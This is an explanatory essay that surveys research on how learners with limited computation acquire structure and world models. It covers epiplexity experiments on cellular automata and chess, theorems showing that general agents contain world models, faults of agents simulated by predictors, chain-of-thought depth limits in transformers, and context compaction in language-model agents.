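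Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row has only shifted 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly, and both measures were low. Under Rule 30, each cell takes its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour holds a 1. The networks made no progress, so all of the output counted as noise for them. Under Rule 54, a cell changes whenever at least one neighbour holds a 1. The loss kept falling slowly, and the estimates showed a lot of structure and some noise.

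A network can learn Rule 30 over fewer steps, and a further experiment made the task harder again by hiding some of the starting cells. The rule ran for four steps on a row of 32 random cells. The network received the starting row without its first h cells, where h ranged from 0 to 5, and predicted the final row one cell at a time. A program can generate these data just by running the rule and deleting h cells, but predicting the final row is harder because it depends on the missing cells.

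No predictor can know the h hidden cells in advance, so the lowest possible loss on the final row is h bits. The networks reached this minimum, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with a procedure that works out the final row for all 2ʰ ways of filling the gap (32 for five hidden cells), then rules out candidates as the true cells appear. Measured epiplexity also rose with h.

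The networks had apparently learned to infer the starting state from the result, which the program that generated the data never does. Finzi and colleagues compare this to Sutskever's example of a detective novel, whose author can choose the murderer first, while the reader has to work out who it is.

A predictor can sometimes work backwards without trying every possibility. In a related experiment, each sequence of 512 symbols came from a new random table, which gave the probabilities of the next symbol after each of eight symbols. The network received the table with the entries for h symbols missing. The generating program only looks up probabilities in the table, but to reach the lowest loss, the network also had to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The networks' final loss matched that of a predictor that uses the available entries and estimates the rest. Measured epiplexity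 was higher when part of the table was missing than when the network received all of it or none.

### When the exact rule takes too long

Rule 54 produces small patterns called gliders, which move along the row and interact in regular ways when they collide. A program can predict the row 64 steps ahead by applying the rule 64 times or by working out where the gliders will end up. Applying the rule takes a short program but many sequential steps, while a longer program that encodes the gliders and their collisions can give an approximate answer sooner.

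Finzi and colleagues trained some transformers to predict the final row directly and others to first write out the row after every four steps, as a language model can write out its working. The extra rows counted towards both the computing time and the length of the message.

With little computation, the direct networks gave the shorter total, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. Above a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, but only when they used sixteen stages of four steps each. Both the total and the measured epiplexity then fell sharply. Networks with two, four or eight stages never beat the direct ones, probably because writing the extra rows took more bits and time than it saved.

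Finzi and colleagues' explanation is that the direct networks learned to recognise more and more gliders and collisions, while the others found the rule itself. This is plausible, but they inferred it from losses and code lengths and do not report examining the networks' internal activations. The direct networks' longer programs could also have contained many unrelated regularities.

They also define this kind of emergence more generally. It occurs when two predictors, one with much less computation than the other, find about the same amount of structure in a single step, but the one with less computation has to learn more over many steps. This gap must grow without limit as the system gets larger. Their main example is Conway's Game of Life, where a predictor that can't run the rule for long could instead learn how gliders and other patterns behave. They have not proved that the Game of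 Life meets the definition, and they think a proof would be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the patterns.

Finzi and colleagues say that a sudden fall in epiplexity, as with Rule 54, is probably uncommon in natural data. A much shorter program for such data may exist, perhaps one that simulates the laws of physics, but running it would take more computation than any real observer could have. They expect that, within realistic limits, predictors with more computation will find more structure.

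### The same chess games in a different order

The order of the data can change the total loss of a fast predictor, but not of an unlimited one. For example, if a text gives two large primes and then their product, the product is easy to predict, but if the product comes first, the primes are very hard to predict. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on eight steps of the cellular automaton Rule 30. The transformers reached the lowest possible loss when the starting row came first, but not when the final row did.

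They then tested the effect of order by training transformers with 1 million to 160 million parameters (adjustable weights) on chess games from the website Lichess. For some networks the moves came before the final board, and for others the board came first. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* points out that the lowest possible loss is the same for both orders. But a predictor given the moves only has to follow them to get the board, while one given the board must infer how the players reached it.

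Putting the board first raised both the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity. The difference disappeared with little computation, probably because the networks had learned only surface patterns that both orders share.

Finzi and colleagues next trained 10-million-parameter networks on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. The order of the original data made little difference on difficult chess puzzles. But the network that had learned with the board first was clearly more accurate at judging, on a nine-point scale, which side was ahead and by how much.

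This supports the idea that the network learned more about positions by inferring the moves. However, each example in the judging task was a board followed by an answer, and this network had been trained to predict what follows a board. In the other network's training data, boards appeared only at the end of a list of moves. Familiarity with the format could explain some of the gain. It explains the results on the puzzles less easily, because those examples were sequences of moves, a format that should have favoured the other network.

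Finzi and colleagues stress that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better results on a new task, because the structure a network has learned may be irrelevant to that task. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, describes the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks as "largely untested". Su and colleagues trained a separate network on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia and computer code, and tested all five networks on seven sets of questions. Networks trained on text with higher epiplexity tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.88), but with only five networks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about zero to 0.99.

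Su and colleagues also used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose training text. This helped slightly for networks of 1.3 billion parameters, whose average accuracy was 43.3 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for an earlier selection method and 42.2 per cent without selection. For networks about a tenth of that size, the new method scored 39.5 per cent and the earlier one 39.4 per cent.

### Learning more than the generating process contains

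The Rule 54 experiment suggests that a learner without enough computation to run the true process can end up learning something more complex than that process. The direct networks' measured epiplexity was higher than that of the networks that apparently found the rule. If the direct networks did learn about gliders, they used a shortcut with substantial structure. It might even count as a world model, since it would describe what is in the row and how that changes, but it would look nothing like the rule, which is not stated in terms of gliders.

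Chess strategy is a more familiar case. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a program that searches every line to the end is also short, but far too slow to use. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. Parameter counts are overestimates of how much a network has learned, but Finzi and colleagues argue that the computation in AlphaZero's training produced new information for a player with limited time.

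Mathematics may work the same way. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* considers all the theorems that Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, would accept. A short program could find them by generating every possible string and checking each one. A predictor with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that stored the most reusable pieces of mathematics.

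A learner can also acquire structure in a system whose path it can't predict. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, in which small differences at the start grow exponentially. They gave it the starting position to 10 bits per coordinate and had it predict a position so much later that an accurate prediction would have needed about 43 more bits of precision. The model did no better with the starting position than without it. But it learned, to a reasonable approximation, the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time and how often the system visits each part.

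How much a learner needs to learn also depends on what it already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of a market simulator's output can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. The code would only help a learner with enough computation to run it. For example, someone who knew Rule 54 but had no time to apply it 64 times would still need to know about gliders to predict the result.

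Finzi and colleagues think, but have not proved, that there is probably no limit to how much longer the best predictive program can be than the program that generated the data, even when the predictor has somewhat more time than the generator. A long program also isn't necessarily organised. A large collection of separate rules of thumb could have the same epiplexity as a detailed model of the world, so we can't tell from epiplexity which of the two a language model has learned.

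Their estimates for real data have the same problem. In their experiments, text had more epiplexity than chess games or images, and more than 99 per cent of the information in the images was noise. For a trillion tokens of text, their formula for very large networks gives an epiplexity of about 11 gigabytes, or 3 per cent of the total information. Some of those 11 gigabytes would presumably describe the world and some how people write, and the estimate can't separate them.

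## What acting requires that predicting does not

We can't tell from the length of a predictor's program whether it contains a model of the world. Agents provide another kind of evidence, because choosing well requires comparing the consequences of different actions, including those the agent doesn't take. Whether an agent needs a world model to do this depends mostly on how many different goals it has to achieve.

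### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" presented a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system steady, such as a thermostat.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves much less than its title claims. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment must always respond to a given state with the same action. The theorem's interpreters call this rule for choosing actions a model of the system, even though it may assign the same action to every state.

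Suppose the keeper of a reservoir wants only to make the water level as predictable as possible. Always leaving the gates fully open is an optimal rule, even though it contains no information about rain or rivers, because the reservoir stays empty and the level therefore has zero entropy.

### Goals that reveal the odds

Richens and colleagues get a stronger result by requiring the agent to be competent at many goals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. They also assume that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and does not change over time.

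A goal might be to reach the kitchen eventually and turn on the dishwasher at the next step. Goals can also offer alternatives. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent has to meet this condition:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × highest possible chance of success

Here δ is a failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

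According to the theorem, anyone who can see how such an agent acts when given different goals can estimate the probability of each next state to within a bounded error. For example, a robot works in a building with a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. It can also press a green button or a red one. An observer who doesn't know the door's odds gives the robot the goal of either pressing green first and then having the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or pressing red first and then having it open more than k times. The robot can't change the odds, so only its choice of button affects its chance of success.

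| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | Red |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | Red |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | Green |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at k = 7, so the observer estimates the odds as seven in ten. The robot would switch there only if the odds were between about 64 and 74 per cent. A robot with δ = 0.2 would have to switch at the same point. If it pressed green at k = 6, for example, it would succeed at most 35 per cent of the time, but it needs to succeed at least 52 per cent of the time, which is 80 per cent of the best possible rate of 65 per cent. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

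By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer can recover all the probabilities. If p is the true probability of an outcome, then

error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because the button is one subgoal and each push adds two, one for pushing the door and one for the result. The table gives the largest possible error for p = 0.7.

| Depth of goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
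|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (10 pushes) | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 (100 pushes) | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 (1,000 pushes) | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect agent can therefore reveal as much if its goals are ten times as long. With 1,000 pushes, one of the two alternatives is almost certain to fail unless k is close to 700, so even a poor agent has to avoid it. For nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks faster than this formula implies, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

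Rare events are an exception. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability, so the agent could treat the outcome as impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that imperfect agents and agents with short goals need to know only the more common transitions.

### What the agent can still do without

The theorem proves that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. The robot's designer could have stored the right button for each k from 0 to 10, which takes eleven bits. An observer could recover the door's odds from this table, even though the robot would never calculate anything with them.

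An agent with only immediate goals may not need even this information. To get a result on its next step, it has to know only which action is most likely to produce that result. It would choose the same key whether its two keys worked 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 2 and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that such choices put no limit on the probabilities, because the same choices would be just as good in a world where every action had the same effect. This proof covers only goals that the agent must reach on the next step. Reaching the kitchen eventually is also a single subgoal, but neither theorem settles what an agent with only goals of that kind must know.

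The proof also relies on goals that make the agent commit to a choice before it has tried anything. If the robot could push the door fifty times before pressing a button, it could start out ignorant and still choose well. So the theorem is about what an agent must already know, and an online agent that can explore safely needs to know less in advance. Richens and colleagues say that some online learning will be necessary in domains where nobody can learn a good model beforehand, and that how fast the agent can interact with the environment will limit that learning.

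An agent can also act without understanding causes well enough to cope with a changed world. The transition probabilities might include the chance that a pump and an alarm both stop at the next step, but not whether one stops the other, which would matter if somebody rewired the building. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

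Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and a simplified version of the method then recovered the probabilities from their choices. With goals that allowed up to 50 attempts, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. But these agents had explicit models and used them to plan, so the experiment shows that the method can find an existing model. It doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

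### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

The failure rate matters more when an agent can choose at random. A robot that tossed a coin to choose its button would succeed half the time for every k, so it would always have at least half the best possible chance without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be less than 0.5. The guarantee is also weaker for an agent that randomises. For 100 pushes, p = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the largest possible error is 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

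The result for hidden states is odder, because it holds even for a robot that can see nothing. The goals have no deadline, so a blind robot that moves at random will eventually push the door as often as necessary. It needs to know the odds only to choose the button, and it may achieve the goal without ever knowing it. The result holds because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect robot would need to know nothing about the world. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

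Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most six openings in ten" covers 848 sequences of results, but the observer can instead offer the robot a choice between two short sequences, such as three openings in a row (a 34.3 per cent chance) or one failure to open (30 per cent). A perfect robot prefers the three openings, but it prefers one failure to four openings in a row (24 per cent). Both choices fit only if the chance of opening is between about 68 and 72 per cent, so two questions about short sequences give a narrower range than the series of questions about ten pushes.

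### Agents that cannot afford the model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. An outfielder, for example, can catch a ball without predicting where it will land, by running so that his angle of gaze stays constant. This rule is enough because he has only one goal. If he also had to throw the ball to any point on the field, he would need other rules or a model. Richens and colleagues, who discuss Brooks's paper, argue that no training method can produce an agent that is competent at a wide range of long tasks unless the agent learns a model along the way.

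Such an agent's program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of a world model. The method for recovering the probabilities is the same for every agent, so combining it with the agent's program gives a program that prints a world model.

Suppose a world has 1,000 states and ten actions, and each action in each state has two possible results, with odds unrelated to the rest. That makes 10,000 probabilities, and recording each to the nearest tenth takes about 3.5 bits, or 35,000 bits in total. If a given failure rate requires this accuracy, an agent with much less memory than that must exceed it for at least some goals. But if every action had the same odds in every state, one number would be enough. The memory needed therefore depends on how regular the world is as well as how large. If a world exceeds its agents' capacity by as much as the big world hypothesis says, none of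 them can be general in this sense.

A small agent can still do well if it has a narrow routine. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model of everything the environment could do from a model of what happens when a particular agent acts in it. In the paper's example, a hidden switch has two positions. One action sets the switch to a random position, and the other leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the switch's position, which is sometimes wrong.

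If one reading in ten is wrong, each reading of "up" multiplies the odds that the switch is up by nine, and each reading of "down" divides them by nine. An agent that could leave the switch alone indefinitely could collect any number of readings, so a complete model has to distinguish infinitely many states of belief. But an agent that always resets the switch after leaving it alone once or twice gets at most three readings between resets, so its odds can take only seven values, from 729 to 1 against to 729 to 1 in favour. A model that covers only this routine is finite, but it can't predict what would happen if the agent left the switch alone ten times.

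### Models that come from reward alone

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, found that an agent can develop a partial model without being trained to predict. At each step, their agents saw a real observation with a fixed probability, and otherwise saw the output of a second network, which received the previous observation and action. Training adjusted both networks only to increase the agent's reward.

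In one task, the agent moves a cart to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. Agents that saw a real observation on one step in ten could do this, and at one step in twenty they succeeded about half the time. Freeman and colleagues then trained new controllers entirely inside the second network and moved them to the real task. The best results came from networks whose agents had seen about 3 to 5 per cent of real observations. When real observations were frequent, the agent did not need the second network, so training did not push that network to learn how the cart and pole moved.

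The models that developed in this way were incomplete. In one of them, the pole balanced at a slant, and a controller trained in that model could swing up the real pole but keep it balanced only for a while. In another task, the agent moved around a grid to collect apples and avoid fires. A typical model correctly predicted how the view would change when the agent moved down or right, but not when it moved up or left. This was enough for the agent to do reasonably well.

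Concentrating on the task can help when the model has to be small. In the pole task, the second network was better for training controllers than a network of the same size trained explicitly to predict the next observation. This advantage disappeared when Freeman and colleagues made the explicit predictor ten times wider.

Freeman and colleagues gave these agents a component with the right inputs and outputs for a model, so the agents did not invent the idea of a model themselves. Even then, the component didn't always become a recognisable model. On the grid, the researchers also tried a network with about nine times as many parameters and fewer built-in assumptions about space. Its outputs made no sense as predictions, yet the agents did almost as well. In the easier task of balancing an upright pole, a controller designed for almost arbitrarily wrong physics can work, so success at one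 task is weak evidence of an accurate model.

### Using a predictor as an agent

One way to turn a good predictor into an agent is to use it to predict what a successful agent would do next, and then take that action. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two faults that such an agent can have even if the predictor is as accurate as its data allow.

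One problem with using a predictor to act is that it treats its own actions as evidence about facts it can't see. Suppose an expert trader always knows whether a share is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. A predictor learns from records that show each trade and its result, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert buys half the time and always makes a profit. If it then trades by imitating the expert, it buys or sells at random and loses half the time. But it still predicts a profit from every trade, because in the records a purchase was always followed by a rise in price. In earlier work, Ortega and others called this an auto-suggestive delusion.

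Douglas and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when a language model has to name the author of a research paper and guesses Maxwell. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence and continue as though Maxwell had written the paper. Training on more human-written text wouldn't correct this, because the inference is sound for what people write.

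The other fault, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence, is that the agent acts as if it will play badly later. They illustrate it with a game where a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and a first diamond followed by any heart loses. Among players who choose at random, one in eight wins with three diamonds and one in four wins after starting with a heart, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart.

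A predictor trained on these games and asked to play like a winner will therefore start with a heart two times in three. It would certainly win if it started with a diamond, because every winner who started that way went on to play two more diamonds, but it wins only two-thirds of its games overall. How often it starts with a diamond depends on how well random players do afterwards, even though it would play the rest of the game perfectly itself.

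Retraining the predictor on its own games can correct this. Half of its wins begin with a diamond and half with a heart, so after one round of retraining it starts with a diamond half the time and wins 75 per cent of its games. It wins 83 per cent after a second round and 90 per cent after a third. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games of this type, repeated retraining leads to the best possible play in the limit, provided that the original players had some chance of taking every action in every state.

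The proof, like other asymptotic results, does not account for how much data this takes. If the game lasted thirty rounds and required thirty diamonds, about one random player in a billion would find the winning sequence. A sample of 10,000 games would almost certainly not include it, so the retrained predictor would settle on hearts.

Once the trading records include the predictor's own trades, half of its purchases lose money, and it learns to predict those losses. Retraining therefore removes its false confidence, but the predictor still lacks the information the expert had. Douglas and colleagues found much the same with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. Ten settings of the code stayed the same, five changed from game to game, and the training games came from experts who knew them all. After a small transformer had also trained on its own attempts, a measure of its false confidence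 that the lock was open fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate in finding the code hardly changed, going from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The experts' games were still very useful, since a network trained only on random attempts succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time.

To test the other fault, they trained a network on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, asked it to play like a winner against an opponent who moved at random, and retrained it twice on its own games. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. However, their measure of incoherence fell after the first retraining and then rose again, ending slightly above its original level for games in which the network moved first. This doesn't contradict their theory, which predicts that incoherence will disappear only in the limit, but it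 doesn't explain why the network improved. The network may have learned how this opponent played, since long games are more common in a list of all possible games than in random play.

Douglas and colleagues think the reinforcement learning that developers often add to language models may help partly by reducing both faults, but they tested only small networks on simple games.

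## Which limits a large language model works under

A language model becomes a different kind of learner when it moves from pretraining (the initial training on a fixed collection of text) to reinforcement learning, and again after release, when its weights stay fixed. Its resources are limited at every stage, but the tightest limit varies, as do the other three differences between an online agent and an offline predictor.

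| Stage | Weights change | Output affects what comes next | Environment changes | Tightest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | No | No | Training computation, good text or parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Training computation and tasks with checkable results |
| Single reply | No | Only through the model's own words | No | Computation per token |
| Long work with tools | No | Yes | Yes | Context length, the amount of text the model can use at once |

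### Pretraining and repeated text

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes between training limited by computation, by data and by model size. Data shortages are becoming more common. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) write in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that computation is increasingly outpacing the supply of high-quality text.

Developers who are short of text can reuse it. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), researchers found in 2023 that up to about four passes through a data set did almost no harm compared with fresh text, and that further passes helped until about the fortieth. Four passes is still a normal choice. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained on four passes through 570 billion tokens of selected web text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model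 for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers repeated their best text and their synthetic text, and left out large amounts of medium-quality text.

Repeating training text too many times makes a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens eventually overfit, and their loss rose. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* estimates that four passes over the text is right only for models of about 3 billion parameters with a standard amount of text, and that larger models should use fewer. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) also finds that larger models should use fewer passes when the amount of unique text is fixed, and *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of passes also depends on the text's subject.

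The argument that scarce data favours simple rules applies to some extent even in pretraining. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, cut their measure of the harm from repeating training data by about 70 per cent. Weight decay introduces a bias that reduces variance, much like adding imaginary heads and tails to a short record of coin tosses.

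### Learning from its own attempts

People publish research reports but rarely publish the searches and dead ends behind them. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives this lack of step-by-step records as a reason to use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. The model's behaviour then determines its training data, so it is an online agent.

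A large language model can restart a task from the same position, which an animal can't, so its mistakes use up computation but don't threaten its survival. One common training method samples a group of attempts at each task and compares their rewards. If two of eight attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, and training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight fail, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The method needs a way to score results, which Sang and colleagues consider difficult for open-ended research.

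### What one pass can compute

A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. It can process the whole input in parallel within a layer, but each layer needs the previous layer's output. A longer input increases the total computation without adding layers, so it doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent steps.

Suppose five people change seats according to a list of instructions, such as "whoever is in seat 1 swaps with whoever is in seat 3". One can follow the list in order, or save time by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one instruction remains. The second method takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million. Because the number of rounds keeps growing with the length of the list, a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough list.

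There might be a cleverer method that always takes the same number of rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a manageable number of components. Most computer scientists believe that the seating problem is outside this class, but nobody has proved it. Widening the network is not a practical remedy, because the width would probably have to grow faster than any power of the input's length (*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, 2025).

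Some kinds of tracking don't need a long chain of steps. For the machine that prints 1s in pairs, a predictor only has to find the last 0 and count the 1s after it, which it can do in parallel. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a single layer was enough for the closely related task of deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

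A model can get round the limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. In the seating problem, it can write the new arrangement after every instruction, so that each pass has only one instruction to apply. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can do. For an input of 1,000 tokens, and ignoring constant factors:

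- About 10 steps (the logarithm of the length) add little, and they know of no specific problem for which so few would help.
- About 1,000 steps are enough to follow any machine with a fixed number of states, including the seating arrangement.
- About a million steps are enough to work out whether one place in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another.

Transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of steps can be any fixed power of the input's length. But running a large model that many times would probably be impractical, and the proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

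Some evidence about training comes from Li, Liu and colleagues, who trained transformers on three tasks that seem to need many steps in sequence, including a version of the seating problem. The networks needed only a few layers when they wrote out the steps, but otherwise needed many layers or failed. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) likewise found that written steps helped on tasks of this kind but not on tasks a network can solve in parallel.

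The number of steps in a pass is fixed but not small. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) counts the longest chain of dependent operations between one written token and the next. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the count is at most 4,490 with the longest input the model accepts, and doubling the input would add only 8. Most of these operations are part of ordinary layer arithmetic, so they don't correspond to 4,490 steps of reasoning.

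Models that generate text differently can have a looser limit. DiffusionGemma, for example, improves a draft over up to 48 passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's limit is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if people can't read the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. It measures models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete, and finds that this time has been doubling about half as fast for models working without written reasoning.

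A model that answers in one pass has to use some shortcut to predict a process that takes many steps to simulate, even if it has learned the rule. If it can write out its working, it may be able to apply the rule step by step, as some networks apparently did with Rule 54. So if a model fails to answer correctly in one pass, that is only weak evidence that it lacks a world model.

### Adapting with fixed weights

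In practice, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, confirm, a model's weights stay fixed once training is over. It can still adapt to its input through attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions:

result at position i = Σ α(i, j) × v(j), summed over the positions j up to and including i

Here v(j) is a list of numbers that the network calculates from position j, and α(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The weights determine how the network calculates both, but the shares also depend on the text. If v(j) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and every toss gets an equal share, the result is the fraction of heads so far. A network with frozen weights can therefore estimate the probability of heads for a coin that was not in its training data.

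Training can produce this ability even if no one intends it to. Suppose each training document records 100 tosses of a different coin, and the coins' probabilities of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that made the same prediction for every toss could do no better than giving heads a probability of 50 per cent, with an average loss of 1 bit per toss. A model that used the counts of heads and tails so far in each document would average about 0.75 bits. Training to reduce the average loss therefore favours weights that carry out a learning procedure. Real documents also differ in their subjects, names and style, so a similar procedure helps to predict them.

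Adapting within the context is more limited than changing the weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a context length. The text in the four passes described in *Loop the Loopies!* was about nine million times as long. Whatever the model picks up from the context also disappears with it unless something stores it. How the model learns from its context also depends on the training data. If every coin in training had landed heads between 45 and 55 per cent of the time, even the best predictor for that collection would never give heads a probability above 55 per cent, however many heads it saw in a row. Further training on new coins could correct this.

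### Work that outgrows the context

When a model uses tools, the record of its work can soon fill the context. If each action and its result take 2,000 tokens, a context of 256,000 tokens holds 128 such steps. A common solution is compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier record. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presented a programming model as the company's first trained to work across several contexts in this way.

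In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent writes a summary when the context is nearly full and continues from the summary and its most recent steps. Reinforcement learning trains the agent both to do the task and to write the summaries. *AutoCompact* (2026) also lets the model choose when to compact, for example after finding the cause of a bug but before starting the repair. When the researchers ignored the trained model's requests to compact, it completed fewer tasks. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trains an agent to keep notes in ordinary files.

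These methods give an agent with fixed weights a memory that changes. In the black-and-white world, this worked as an alternative to tracking. But the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. A detail that looked irrelevant on Monday may explain a bug on Thursday, and if the summary left it out, the agent may have to rediscover it.

### Three human limits

People work under a different combination of limits. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces many features of human thought to a short life, the limited computing power of a single brain, and the inability to copy what one brain knows into another.

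People have short lives, so they must learn from little data. Nobody gets a million hours of experience, and people who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. But GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. For a language model, scarce data therefore favours simple rules mainly on subjects where the model may have only a few examples, such as a rare language or the habits of a new user.

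The limit on computation also applies to language models, but in a different form. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the fastest people use methods that take about 50, because those methods fit in a short booklet. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, too many for a person or a language model to memorise the best move for each. A limited number of parameters favours compact methods, just as limited human memory does.

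Pretraining puts little time pressure on a model, because a standard transformer does the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one. A procedure that needs less computation may still have an advantage if it leaves more of the network free for other work. Time matters much more once users wait for replies or pay for them by the token. Suppose that tokens cost one cent per 1,000, and that a model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 80 per cent of the time with 500. The longer reasoning costs an extra 4.5 cents, so it is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than 45 cents. But the user pays this price, and the model will take it into account only if its training or instructions make it do so.

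The limit on communication mostly disappears, because developers can copy everything a model has learned. Griffiths explains teaching and language partly as ways for people to make up for being unable to copy knowledge like this. Some of the limit remains when an agent continues its work in a new context, because it has the same weights but only a written account of what it was doing, like someone taking over a colleague's project.

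### Where control resides

Some researchers think that this dependence on written messages is a basic weakness of present agents. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (April 2026) starts from the claim that prediction in brains developed to improve action, and that the parts of a brain that predict and act are closely connected. Developers instead train a language model mainly to predict records of human activity, then connect it to a runtime, ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions. The runtime typically controls which tools are available, what gets stored, how to recover from errors and when to stop. The model receives information about these things only if the runtime includes it in the model's input.

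According to the paper, this makes agents sensitive to small changes in how the runtime presents the same task. An agent trained on records of what other people did may also be poor at judging the results of its own actions. But it starts with solutions that would have taken it a long time to discover, and developers can inspect and restrict what it does at the boundary between model and runtime.

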